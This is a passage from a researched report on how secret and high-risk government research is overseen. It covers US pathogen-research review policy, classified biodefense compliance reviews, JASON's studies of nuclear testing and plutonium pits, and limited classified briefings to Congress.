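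Inglesby accepted secrecy in some cases, having signed the editors' statement in 2003 and opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in 2012. In *Perspectives on Enhanced PPP Research Transparency and Security*, Inglesby complained that nobody had publicly described who took part in the reviews. Without names, outsiders could not tell whether the committee included anyone with expertise in laboratory accidents, or whether its members had a stake in the research. They also could not check the committee's most important finding on the two approved projects without seeing its reasoning. That finding was that no safer method would answer the same scientific question equally well.

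Even the committee's chair reportedly wanted more openness. This claim is third-hand, from *Secretive Committee On Risky Virus Research Should Be More Open, Chair Says* (2022), an account in the conservative outlet The Federalist of a letter from a Republican member of Congress. But GAO auditors had similar concerns, and in 2023 they recommended that the health department disclose the committee's composition and expertise and explain how it applied its criteria. The department had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

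Officials defended what they withheld about risk reviews in general. Food and Drug Administration staff told the GAO that no rule required them to publish more. ASPR and NIH officials pointed out that their websites already explained some review procedures. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that disclosure decisions should take account of security risks and private or proprietary information. ASPR does not publish details of proposals the government declined to fund.

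The last two points are good reasons to withhold a laboratory protocol or a rejected scientist's ideas, but poor reasons to withhold a list of reviewers or a general account of why the committee approved something. Reviewers of such a contentious subject may face harassment, which is a better argument for anonymity. But since June 2025 the NIH has posted the membership of universities' biosafety committees and expected those committees to publish their minutes. The public could therefore look up who had reviewed routine genetic experiments at a local university, but not who had approved the enhanced flu viruses.

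### The rules that replaced it

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy covering both dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens. Scientists would first assess whether the policy covered their own work, which a review body at their institution would then examine. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the policy was also supposed to clarify which experiments needed the health department's review.

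The policy had little time to work before President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 and told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In a notice the following month, quoted by the University of Maine, NIH ended support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement late, on July 20, 2026, as the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

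The new policy bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or recreating an extinct microbe. The serious consequences can include an information hazard, so a project can fall under the ban partly because of what others could learn from it. Purely computational work is generally exempt, and it is odd that this exemption covers the design of new biological agents, since a design is also information.

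If a project might lead to one of the seven outcomes, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Several of the body's rules address complaints about the old committee. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations that leaves out sensitive details. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work was not covered, which lets it look for projects that nobody referred. The funding agency still makes the final decision, and the policy does not require the body to publish its reasoning on individual projects.

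The policy requires much less of journals. Editors "could consider" giving risky manuscripts a stricter review than ordinary peer review, and authors must describe their precautions and the status of their institution's review in the cover letter only if the journal asks. More than twenty years after the editors' statement, journals can still choose whether to screen papers for misuse.

Some supporters of tighter controls doubt that the policy will work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the controversy, relays Lipsitch's view that it is very uncertain how officials will apply the policy, and that it could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research related to infectious disease. The definitions leave reviewers a lot of discretion, so their reasoning will matter at least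 as much as it did under P3CO.

Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the new body and until mid-November to issue guidance to universities. *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a Harvard Medical School compliance page with entries as late as November 16, still told researchers to watch for that guidance. ASPR's page says that a federally funded research center will administer the body to protect its independence, with further details to come "at a later date". NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps potentially dangerous projects on hold until the agency has its own requirements in place. Huxiu reported in September that 40 projects were still waiting, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

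## Classified biodefense projects and their internal compliance review

Governments do some of the most sensitive work on dangerous microbes in secret, to prepare defenses against germ weapons, and journals and funders can't screen research they don't see. When the US government set up the NSABB, it excluded research that was classified from the start, as Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004) notes, and left each agency to check its own secret projects. Each agency mainly has to check whether a project complies with the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons.

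Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bars member states from making or keeping microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bars weapons and delivery equipment made to spread them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Scientists testing a vaccine need some of the microbe it protects against, which a weapons program would also need. Quantity helps to tell the two apart, since a few grams may be reasonable for a test but tens of kilograms would not be. But much depends on a project's purpose, and secrecy keeps other states from seeing the evidence of it.

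### The projects reported in 2001

On September 4, 2001, the *New York Times* disclosed three secret US projects that imitated steps an enemy might take to build a germ arsenal. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) relied heavily on unnamed officials. Tucker later identified the agency behind each project.

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997. It first tried to obtain a small Soviet-designed germ bomb that it feared was for sale. When that failed, it had a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, build and test a model that lacked a fuse and other working parts. The agency's lawyers approved the project because its intent was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after it was under way. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which also found no treaty violation. After the tests ended in 2000, officials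 debated the project's legality again and could not agree. One State Department official argued that the treaty's ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it.

In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, to see how easily a terrorist could do the same. The factory made only harmless substitutes for germs. Former officials said the Pentagon never reported it to the White House, and Miller and colleagues mention no legal review of it. On the day their story appeared, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke told reporters that all such work had gone through legal reviews and "a heavy consultation process" between agencies, according to the Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001).

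In early 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency's Project Jefferson planned to recreate an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to test the American vaccine against it. Pentagon lawyers said this would comply with the treaty. Clarke said that nobody had yet made the strain and that the agency's director wanted more legal review and briefings first.

Former officials told the *Times* that nobody had briefed President Clinton on any of these programs, although he took a strong interest in germ weapons. One of them conceded that someone should have been responsible for checking the projects against the country's arms control promises. Accounts differ on whether Congress knew. Tucker wrote that Congress was not informed when agencies began secret studies that went beyond a 1975 White House guideline on permitted biodefense work. The CIA and the Pentagon both said they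 had briefed the appropriate members. Both accounts could be true, since an agency can brief a committee on one project without telling Congress that its policy has changed.

Lawyers could still disagree about whether Clear Vision was legal. Its critics argued that the treaty's clause on weapons is an unconditional ban, unlike its clause on microbes, under which purpose matters. The wording doesn't fully support them, because the weapons clause also refers to "hostile purposes". James Leonard, who had led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, told the *Times* that the secret research as described to him was "foolish, but not illegal". The better-founded complaint is that the CIA's own lawyers ruled on the CIA's project and that officials elsewhere could object only once it was under way.

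### The review at the Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security later set up a much more orderly system for its own research. Much of the concern was about the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick, Maryland, a laboratory that studies what terrorists could do with dangerous microbes. In December 2006 Battelle, the contractor on Clear Vision, won the contract to run it.

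An August 2005 directive required the department to assess each relevant project before funding it, and again if it changed significantly. Two documents describe the process in detail. One is by a University of Maryland researcher, Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*. The other is CISSM's *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (2009), which reports on a February 2008 meeting where officials from five countries explained their procedures. (CISSM is the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland.)

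A Compliance Review Group, whose members all work for the department, makes the decisions. The deputy secretary or a designee chairs it, and the other members include the general counsel, the head of policy and the under secretary for science and technology. The under secretary is also the group's executive secretary and is responsible for bringing doubtful projects to it, yet the laboratory and the compliance office that prepares the cases are both part of the under secretary's own directorate. Okutani describes the office's analysts as totally independent of the scientists whose work they assess. That may be true day to day, but both ultimately report to the under secretary.

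The scientists or contractors doing the work submit a project summary and a completed 22-question checklist. Seven of the questions come from the NSABB's list of "experiments of concern", such as making a microbe resistant to treatment. Others cover equipment and the microbes involved. One is whether the project is related to developing or keeping an agent for use as a weapon. Hardly anyone would answer yes to that, so the factual questions are probably more useful. In the summary, the scientists or contractors must explain why the project is needed and whether intelligence prompted it.

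The office then sorts projects by how much scrutiny they need:

- If a project raises no apparent concern, the group's members receive a short written description.
- If it might look suspicious to outsiders, for instance because it studies how to produce or spread an agent, the compliance officer also briefs them in person.
- If it involves an experiment of concern, or types and quantities of microbes that could cast doubt on its purpose, the lead scientist or program manager briefs them too, and every member must sign the decision.

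In 2008 the office was reviewing about 150 projects a year, and the group met two or three times a year. That comes to roughly 50 to 75 projects a meeting, so the members must depend heavily on how the office sorts them.

In general, nobody may begin a project until the group approves it, although urgent work that raises no concern can start earlier. The group can refuse a project that is legal but "too risky", and it discusses whether a project needs to be classified at all. The department warns its researchers that working without this approval could break US criminal law. All the members must agree, and if they can't, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides.

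By February 2008, no case had reached the Secretary. The office may have fixed or dropped doubtful projects before they got that far, or members of the same department may have seldom opposed one another. A count of rejected and altered projects would help distinguish these explanations, but CISSM gives none.

Other agencies had looser rules than Homeland Security. The Pentagon spent $913 million on biodefense in 2007, compared with Homeland Security's $136 million. Pentagon projects went ahead unless someone stopped them. Each part of the Pentagon certified its own compliance and reported once a year, and a central review group met only when someone asked. The intelligence agencies were still designing a common system. Homeland Security had the strictest review, but it had run none of the three projects disclosed in 2001.

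Outsiders saw very little of this. Homeland Security kept its compliance findings in an internal database. In 2007 Battelle created a panel of outside scientists to review the laboratory's work, but did not announce their names. According to Okutani, the panel could express concerns but had no authority to recommend changes. A presidential directive that year set up another review group, drawn from several agencies, whose membership and procedures were not public. Okutani concluded that the government now knew more about its own research, but that people outside it still knew little about who was doing what research and why.

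### Can an agency reassure others about its own work?

In February 2004 the laboratory's deputy director gave a talk with slides that listed modifying, packaging and dispersing pathogens among the laboratory's planned subjects. Anyone could download the slides until about April. The slides prompted Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel's commentary *Biodefense crossing the line*, which was hard to dismiss as uninformed because Leonard had negotiated the treaty and Richard Spertzel had worked at the Army's biodefense institute and for the UN commission that inspected Iraq. The commentary helped start a debate about whether the United States should do such work in secret.

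Tucker developed the case against self-review most fully. An agency's lawyers may come under pressure to find loopholes, because the agency has invested money and standing in the project. Even an honest review does little to reassure foreign governments, which cannot see a rival's intentions and so respond to its capabilities. They may start similar work to avoid falling behind, and some of it may turn into weapons work. Tucker argued that if Iran had secretly carried out the same three projects, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of violating the treaty.

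Officials defending secrecy thought openness would show enemies where the country was vulnerable. "The less information we give them about it, the better," Clarke said. Okutani gives the example of government researchers who found a threat to the water supply that a small change in official standards would remove. The responsible department changed the standards without explaining why. Publishing the finding before the change would have helped only an attacker.

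But that example justifies hiding a weakness, and the critics mostly wanted to know which projects existed and why. Clarke's answers suggest that the government could have said more. The existence of Project Jefferson was never classified, and when reporters pressed Clarke, Clarke said that no detail revealed so far had harmed the program.

There is some historical evidence for both sides. From 1969 into the 1990s, the Army ran its medical biodefense program without classifying the work, though it could classify sensitive results. Foreign scientists worked in its laboratories, and a joint project with Argentina produced a vaccine against a local hemorrhagic fever. Openness was therefore practical for a large body of defensive research. But it did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop making germ weapons, and the Soviets greatly expanded their program just after the United States renounced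 its own. The disclosures of 2001 caused less trouble abroad than critics might have expected, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* indicates. However, governments may have had private doubts, and the September 11 attacks came a week later.

### Possible outside checks

A committee of three experts from outside government, all cleared to Secret, hears about every biological and chemical defense project at Canada's defense ministry, including the classified ones. Its members visit laboratories, inspect stocks and can talk to staff away from the site. The chair picks new members from scientific societies' nominees, and the committee publishes an annual report. This arrangement is much stronger than Battelle's anonymous panel, but the published report covers only unclassified work, so Canadians can learn that named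 people looked at the secret projects but not what they thought of them. A standing group of cleared academics, such as the JASON group in the United States, could do a similar job.

Germany goes further by including foreign nationals on the council that reviews its military biodefense proposals. It could do this easily because it had only 15 to 20 projects a year and classified none of them.

Participants in the 2008 meeting disagreed about whether a second agency should review projects. Many thought this unnecessary and too slow, and said that officials would notice violations anyway. Others wanted it only for projects close to the legal limit, because agencies have a conflict of interest and informal contacts had not always worked. The narrower version seems sensible, since it would cover a few projects a year. Australia already had a similar review by a committee with members from the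 foreign affairs, health and attorney general's departments, though its program had only about 35 people.

Clear Vision shows the limits of review by other agencies. Several departments reviewed the project and approved it. When a State Department official later objected, the CIA kept insisting that it had the legal authority to do such tests. US law now gives a State Department official a seat, with some exceptions, in interagency groups that review American programs, according to the U.S. Code's *Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance*. But this doesn't help if an agency settles the matter internally. Tucker proposed a board of several agencies and detailed reports to the congressional intelligence committees, but accepted that officials could still collude.

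Neither cleared experts nor a second agency would give foreign governments any information directly. Treaty members agreed in 1986 and 1991 to exchange yearly declarations about their biodefense programs, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* explains that these are political promises with no legal force, and that participation in the early years was poor. The United States presented its declarations as a model, yet left out all three projects. Tucker wanted it to list every project, including classified ones, and omit only the dangerous technical details. This would cost little, and a government caught leaving something out would have to explain the omission. But a declaration is only a government's own account of its work, and a project's title can sometimes reveal the weakness it studies.

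Foreign experts could check some of that through peer-review visits, in which a government invites officials and scientists from other countries to look at its laboratories and question its staff. France held a trial exercise in 2013. Because visits are voluntary and the host chooses the site, a visit can show that one laboratory is in good order but can't rule out a secret project somewhere else.

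Compulsory inspections would be a stronger check on compliance, but shortly before the 2001 disclosures the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement to create them. Officials told the *Times* that protecting the secret projects was a significant reason. Clarke denied this but listed the exposure of biodefense capabilities among the objections. Protecting secrets during inspections is still American policy. A 2018 Air Force instruction, reported by the Federation of American Scientists, requires even the most tightly guarded programs to obey the treaties and requires officials to shield those programs from unnecessary exposure during verification.

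### The arrangements in 2025 and 2026

The detailed descriptions of the Homeland Security group date from 2007 and 2008, and its rules may have changed since. Its compliance office was still inside the science directorate in 2019, according to slides by its regulatory manager, O'Donnell (2019). By then it was also checking areas such as laboratory safety and animal care across the department. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS announces intent to re-award $480M National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* reports that the department plans to give the next ten-year contract to the laboratory's current operator, a Battelle institute that has held the existing contract since 2015.

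Other countries still have no right to check whether these projects comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. Dando and Whitby (2025) describe two decades of stalemate over verification, which eased only in 2022, when the United States told a treaty conference that members needed to find ways to "enhance mutual assurance". A working group has since discussed transparency and compliance. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). When the group met again on December 7, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded it that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

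## JASON, a standing group of scientists with security clearances

JASON is a group of scientists with security clearances that has studied technical problems, many of them secret, for US government agencies since 1960. Unlike Homeland Security's biodefense reviewers, who worked for the department that ran the projects, JASON's members have jobs elsewhere, mostly as university professors, and they choose the group's new members themselves. Some of JASON's older secret studies are now public, at least in summary, so outsiders can compare their conclusions with what happened later.

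### How the group works

Senior scientists and government advisers started JASON to bring talented younger researchers, mostly physicists, into national security work. *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* (Garwin, 1995) describes how the group works. An agency supplies background material, often classified, and sends people to brief the members. The members meet for two or three days in Washington each spring and fall, and work together for six or seven weeks in the summer, typically preparing about ten substantial reports. In 1995 about half the reports were unclassified, and the group tried to write public versions of the others. A steering committee of members oversees the work, and an outside organization handles the administration. That organization was first the Institute for Defense Analyses, then SRI International, and is now the MITRE Corporation.

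JASON had about 50 members in 2002, all tenured professors at major research universities, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). Tenure gives them much of their independence, because they keep their salaries even if they give an agency an unwelcome answer. They can also spend weeks on one problem, which is more time than most reviewers have. The biosecurity board, for example, had a day and a half for its second meeting on the flu papers.

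Sponsors' control over the questions has varied. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for a summer's studies as a block, and members chose topics within it. Seymour Deitchman, who worked with the group in 1966, wrote from memory almost 40 years later in *An Insider's Account* that the Pentagon had to agree to the topics but, to his knowledge, never refused one. In the nuclear studies from 1995 onward, the Energy Department or Congress set the question.

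### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

In 1966 North Vietnam was sending troops and supplies south through a few mountain passes into Laos. American bombing barely interrupted the traffic because the North Vietnamese quickly repaired the road. Deitchman often heard military planners say that "a few nukes" would close the passes for good. As far as he knew, this was just talk and not a formal Pentagon position, but four JASON members took it seriously enough to study it that summer.

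In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) mainly considered military questions and tried to avoid moral and political ones. They agreed that nuclear weapons would destroy bridges and airfields, and could block forest trails with fallen trees. But "a tree can only be blown down once", and they guessed that 50,000 workers could reopen many of the trails within a month or two. Replacing the existing bombing campaign would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year. War games at two research organizations had made the weapons look more useful, but they simulated short campaigns in which large armies were fighting intense battles within a few days. Dyson, Gomer and colleagues expected that in a longer game the enemy would retreat into the forest and the war would return to stalemate.

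They then asked what would happen if the Soviet Union or China gave similar weapons to the other side. American forces were concentrated in 14 vulnerable bases, where even occasional nuclear attacks would cause extremely high casualties. The scientists concluded that the United States would gain no decisive advantage by using nuclear weapons first and could lose a great deal.

The authors acknowledged that most experts already believed this, though more from intuition than analysis. They spent only three person-months on the study and called almost all its conclusions tentative.

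It's unclear how much the study changed. Deitchman remembered that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had read the summer's work by early September and mainly asked about a different proposal, a sensor barrier against infiltration. He heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons after that fall, and inferred that the study had worked. But in February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked that planners examine nuclear options for relieving the besieged base at Khe Sanh.

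The United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, so nobody tested the main conclusion. Khe Sanh offers some support for part of it, the four authors' claim that the Americans' main difficulty was finding enemy troops, not a lack of firepower. By Deitchman's account, sensors from the barrier project helped the defenders find the besiegers and hit them with ordinary artillery and bombs. Deitchman had helped design the barrier, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

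The study became public after 36 years. Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated* recounts that the researcher Peter Hayes requested it in 1984 and that the Pentagon sent it in December 2002, after Dyson said that nothing in it justified keeping it secret. Secrecy made sense in 1967 because the authors had described how an enemy could attack bases full of American troops, but that reason no longer applied once the war ended in 1975.

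### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

In 1995 the Clinton administration was negotiating a nuclear test ban treaty, and officials disagreed about whether it should allow small tests. The Pentagon wanted to keep testing at yields of up to 500 tons of TNT, according to The Independent's *US backs end to nuclear testing*. The Energy Department asked JASON how far tests of various sizes would increase confidence in the existing weapons.

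The physicist Sidney Drell led the study and added four people with long careers in the nuclear weapons laboratories, three of them bomb designers. They knew the weapons far better than most academics could. They also had reason to favor more testing, so their agreement made the conclusions somewhat more credible.

Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, found that the United States could have high confidence in its stockpile, based on more than 1,000 past tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. They also considered small tests. In a process called "boosting", a little fusion fuel increases the power of a weapon's first stage, or primary. They argued that a 500-ton test can show whether boosting begins, and so give some confidence that the primary would reach full power. But the main long-term worry was that parts would age and their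 replacements would come from a changed manufacturing process. A test in 1996 could not check a part made in 2015, so the tests would have to continue indefinitely and the treaty would no longer ban testing.

The panel thought that tests too small to start boosting had limited value, and that the smallest tests required changes to the device that made it behave quite differently from the real weapon. It gave priority to inspecting weapons, replacing aging parts and increasing the margin by which each primary exceeded the minimum power it needed. It supported a permanent test ban, provided the United States could withdraw if it found a serious problem.

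The summary was unclassified, but the Energy Department still controlled its release. Drell spent several weeks briefing officials and leaving them copies. On August 4 a senator read out an excerpt to support spending $50 million on very small tests. Garwin, who co-wrote the study, complained that the senator had taken it out of context. The full summary supports his complaint, because the panel had found no persuasive case for using such tests to detect small changes in the weapons. The department then made the full summary public by giving it to another senator. If the department had withheld it, the excerpt might have gone uncorrected.

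A week later, in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* (1995), President Clinton said that he would seek "a true zero yield" ban. The timing suggests that the study contributed to his decision, though he also had political reasons for a ban. Opponents noticed that Drell had earlier led a group that reached the opposite conclusion. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power* called the reason for the change "unclear". Readers of the four-page summary couldn't tell why the conclusion had changed, because the detailed case was in the classified report.

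The record since then supports the panel's conclusion. Successive presidents have continued the moratorium on explosive testing, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes. In 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told senators that the laboratory directors and the responsible military commander had again certified the stockpile as reliable, in testimony quoted by the Russian state agency TASS. Under the moratorium, these officials cannot confirm that judgment with an explosive test. The panel assumed that the United States would develop no new designs, so its conclusion does not extend to new kinds of warhead.

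### Losing sponsors in 2002 and 2019

In late 2001 DARPA told JASON to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. According to *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011), the group replied that it chose its own members and that the three did not meet its criteria. DARPA then canceled its $1.5 million contract with JASON, which threatened the whole group because other agencies sent their money through the same channel. A DARPA spokesperson told Physics Today (*JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract*, 2002) that JASON had too many physicists and had not adapted to the end of the Cold War. JASON member Roy Schwitters called this "nonsense", pointing out that the group had added biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers.

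When a group reviews its sponsor's claims, letting the sponsor pick the members is worse than letting the group pick its own, though a group that picks its own can become narrow. Representative Rush Holt argued that DARPA's demand to choose JASON members would compromise the group's objectivity. On May 10, 2002, a different Pentagon office signed a $3.3 million contract for JASON's work, and JASON kept control of its membership.

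The Pentagon let JASON's main contract expire on March 31, 2019, and the news came out at a House hearing on April 9 (Aftergood, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, 2019). The Pentagon told Inside Defense that ending the arrangement made "economic sense", since the studies had cost about $35 million over five years. That is about $7 million a year, very little by the Pentagon's standards, and 28 members of Congress asked for a fuller explanation. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, then gave JASON a contract through January 2020 (Physics World, *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure*, 2019). It later moved to extend the contract for up to a year while the Pentagon tried to restore its own.

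The members did not need this money to live on, but without a contract the group could not meet or receive secret briefings. For a time, its survival therefore depended on an agency whose work it was reviewing. JASON was still producing studies for the NNSA through MITRE in March 2026.

### How long plutonium pits last

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon's primary. Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium, so old pits might eventually fail. The United States stopped making pits in large numbers in 1989, and the NNSA has wanted to build new pit factories. Estimates of how long pits last therefore affect decisions worth tens of billions of dollars.

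In 2006 the government's weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore reported that most plutonium pits in nuclear warheads would last at least 85 years. Earlier estimates had ranged from 45 to 60 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Longer Life Seen for Warhead Pits*. Congress had required JASON to review the laboratories' work. JASON's review, *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), found their method valid and concluded that most types of pit had minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. For the other types, the laboratories had proposed remedies or were already carrying them out.

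The method compares a weapon's performance margin *M* with the uncertainty *U* in that margin. A pit reaches the end of its life at the time *T* when aging has reduced the margin to the size of the uncertainty, or *M*(*T*) = *U*(*T*). If the margin starts at *M*₀ and shrinks by a known amount *S* each year, while the uncertainty stays at *U*₀, then:

*T* = (*M*₀ − *U*₀) / *S*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin starts at 10 units and shrinks by 0.05 a year. If the uncertainty is 4 units, the pit lasts 120 years. If the uncertainty is 9 units, it lasts 20 years, even though the plutonium ages at the same rate. For weapons with small margins, the estimated lifetime therefore depends heavily on how scientists estimate the uncertainty, and JASON made further peer review of those estimates its highest priority.

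The NNSA published both headline figures in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) without explaining why JASON's was higher. A longer public version of JASON's review followed in January 2007. JASON had assessed the laboratories' data and calculations but had done no experiments of its own. The lifetimes of particular weapons stayed secret.

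Later evidence is mostly reassuring. In 2012 Livermore scientists reported no unexpected aging in plutonium up to an equivalent age of 150 years. But in 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel told lawmakers that aging was one reason to make new pits. The basis for his statement was classified, according to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*, so outsiders could not weigh it against the published findings.

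A Senate committee then asked for a new JASON assessment. NNSA (2020) explained in its cover letter that the request was too broad for one summer, so the agency, JASON and committee staff had agreed to start with a short letter. JASON delivered it in November 2019, with its formal findings in a secret appendix. In the public part, JASON reported no impending problem but criticized the laboratories for giving aging research too little priority over the previous decade. It also urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible".

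That advice helped the NNSA, although the letter could not have been the original reason for the agency's production plan, which dated from 2018. JASON depended on an emergency contract from the NNSA that had about two months left to run, which is relevant to how far a reader should trust the letter. No public evidence shows that the contract influenced the letter, and the letter's criticism of the laboratories is some evidence that it did not. JASON also gave a sensible reason for haste. Rebuilding the factories would take so long that, even if all went well, some pits would be 80 years old before replacements were ready.

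Congress commissioned a full study in its 2024 spending legislation. In the summary of that study, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), JASON reported that some effects of aging had appeared after 2010, but that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and the changes did not cast doubt on present weapons performance. JASON again supported building the capacity to make pits, but this time said it "may be needed" for future problems.

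JASON's two-page summary was dated March 25, 2026, and marked "unclassified". When the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, requested it, the NNSA sent the pages with all the text blacked out, citing an exemption for privileged internal communications rather than the one for classified information. The Union of Concerned Scientists published the redacted pages on July 15 in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). Public comment on the NNSA's draft environmental study of pit production closed the next day, according to *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) by the campaign group SRS Watch. Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026) reported that the agency released the summary's text on August 7 but kept the full report secret.

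The released pages discuss research schedules and general findings, with no visible details of weapon design. They give little reason for the earlier redaction, and they weaken the NNSA's case for urgency. But JASON's summary gives no new estimate of pit lifetime and addresses only "present" performance, so the campaign group SRS Watch read too much into the pages when it took them as support for its view that the country needs no new pits. The NNSA's laboratories are due to deliver updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030. The 2006 estimate of a century has held up so far, but the oldest evidence from real stockpile pits covers only a few decades, so it has not been tested against stockpile pits near that age.

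## Classified briefings to legislators

Congress required JASON's latest plutonium study by law, and its members can ask to read the secret version. Voters choose legislators, so an agency with something to hide can't pick them the way it might pick a panel of scientists. Legislators don't need security clearances, although their staff do. Together, legislators can cut off a program's money or change the law it depends on, which no advisory board can do. But the executive branch largely decides which members hear about which secrets, and a member who learns something alarming can do little alone.

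### Who hears which secrets

Intelligence agencies normally report to the House and Senate intelligence committees, which together have about 40 of Congress's 535 members. The strictest rules cover covert action, in which the US government hides its role in an operation to influence events abroad. According to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?*, the president must issue an authorization called a finding for each operation, put it in writing within 48 hours of the decision, and report it to the committees before the operation starts.

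A 1980 law makes an exception for the most sensitive operations, letting the president give advance notice to only eight members of Congress if "extraordinary circumstances" affecting vital US interests make this essential (Cumming, *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, 2011). This "Gang of Eight" consists of the two party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Congress tightened the rule in its intelligence authorization law for 2010 (Congressional Research Service, *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, 2013). A president who limits a briefing must now explain why in writing, give the other committee members a general description, and reconsider the limit within 180 days.

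For other sensitive secrets, mainly programs that collect intelligence, agencies often brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the two congressional intelligence committees. *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012) describes these sessions as generally oral. The Congressional Research Service (2019) adds that they leave no written record and that members take no notes.

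Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained in 2006 that members of the Gang of Eight could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they had heard with committee colleagues. Yet the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports that congressional researchers found arguably nothing in statute to stop the committees' leaders from telling their fellow members. The ban on telling colleagues may be only a custom, but members have good reason to respect it, because an agency could tell them less next time if they broke it.

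### Rockefeller's handwritten letter

On July 17, 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney and intelligence officials told Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants. Rockefeller had held his post since January, but his staff told UPI (2005) that he first learned of the program at this briefing. He could not discuss it with his staff or even with other senators on the committee, according to Talking Points Memo.

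Rockefeller wrote to Cheney the same day. The Norman Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter* explains that he wrote the letter by hand because he could not tell even a typist. Media Matters (2006) quotes the central passage, in which he called himself "neither a technician, nor an attorney" and said he could not consult staff or counsel on his own. He wrote that he therefore could not fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it. He sealed a copy in an envelope and kept it in the committee's secure rooms.

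The *New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, and Rockefeller released his letter three days later. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, replied in a statement quoted by *The Washington Times* (2005) that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch and "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Rockefeller could indeed have asked for more briefings or pressed the few other members who knew. But most of a senator's tools need other senators' votes, and he could not tell those senators why he wanted their votes.

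Cheney later claimed that nobody in the briefings had objected. In an interview excerpted in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*, he dismissed the letter as self-protection and said Rockefeller had to ask Cheney's office for a copy. The letter is still the best public evidence of what one listener thought at the time. Without notes or minutes, the other disputed points depend on the memories of participants, who have reputations to protect.

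The administration may also have briefed too few people. In January 2006, more than four years after the program began, the Congressional Research Service concluded in a memorandum that the limited briefings appeared inconsistent with the law. The surveillance did not seem to be a covert action, so the full committees should have been told about it.

### A warning without details

Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew much more in 2011 than Rockefeller had in 2003. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The intelligence surveillance court, which meets in secret, had accepted that the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls met this test. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said.

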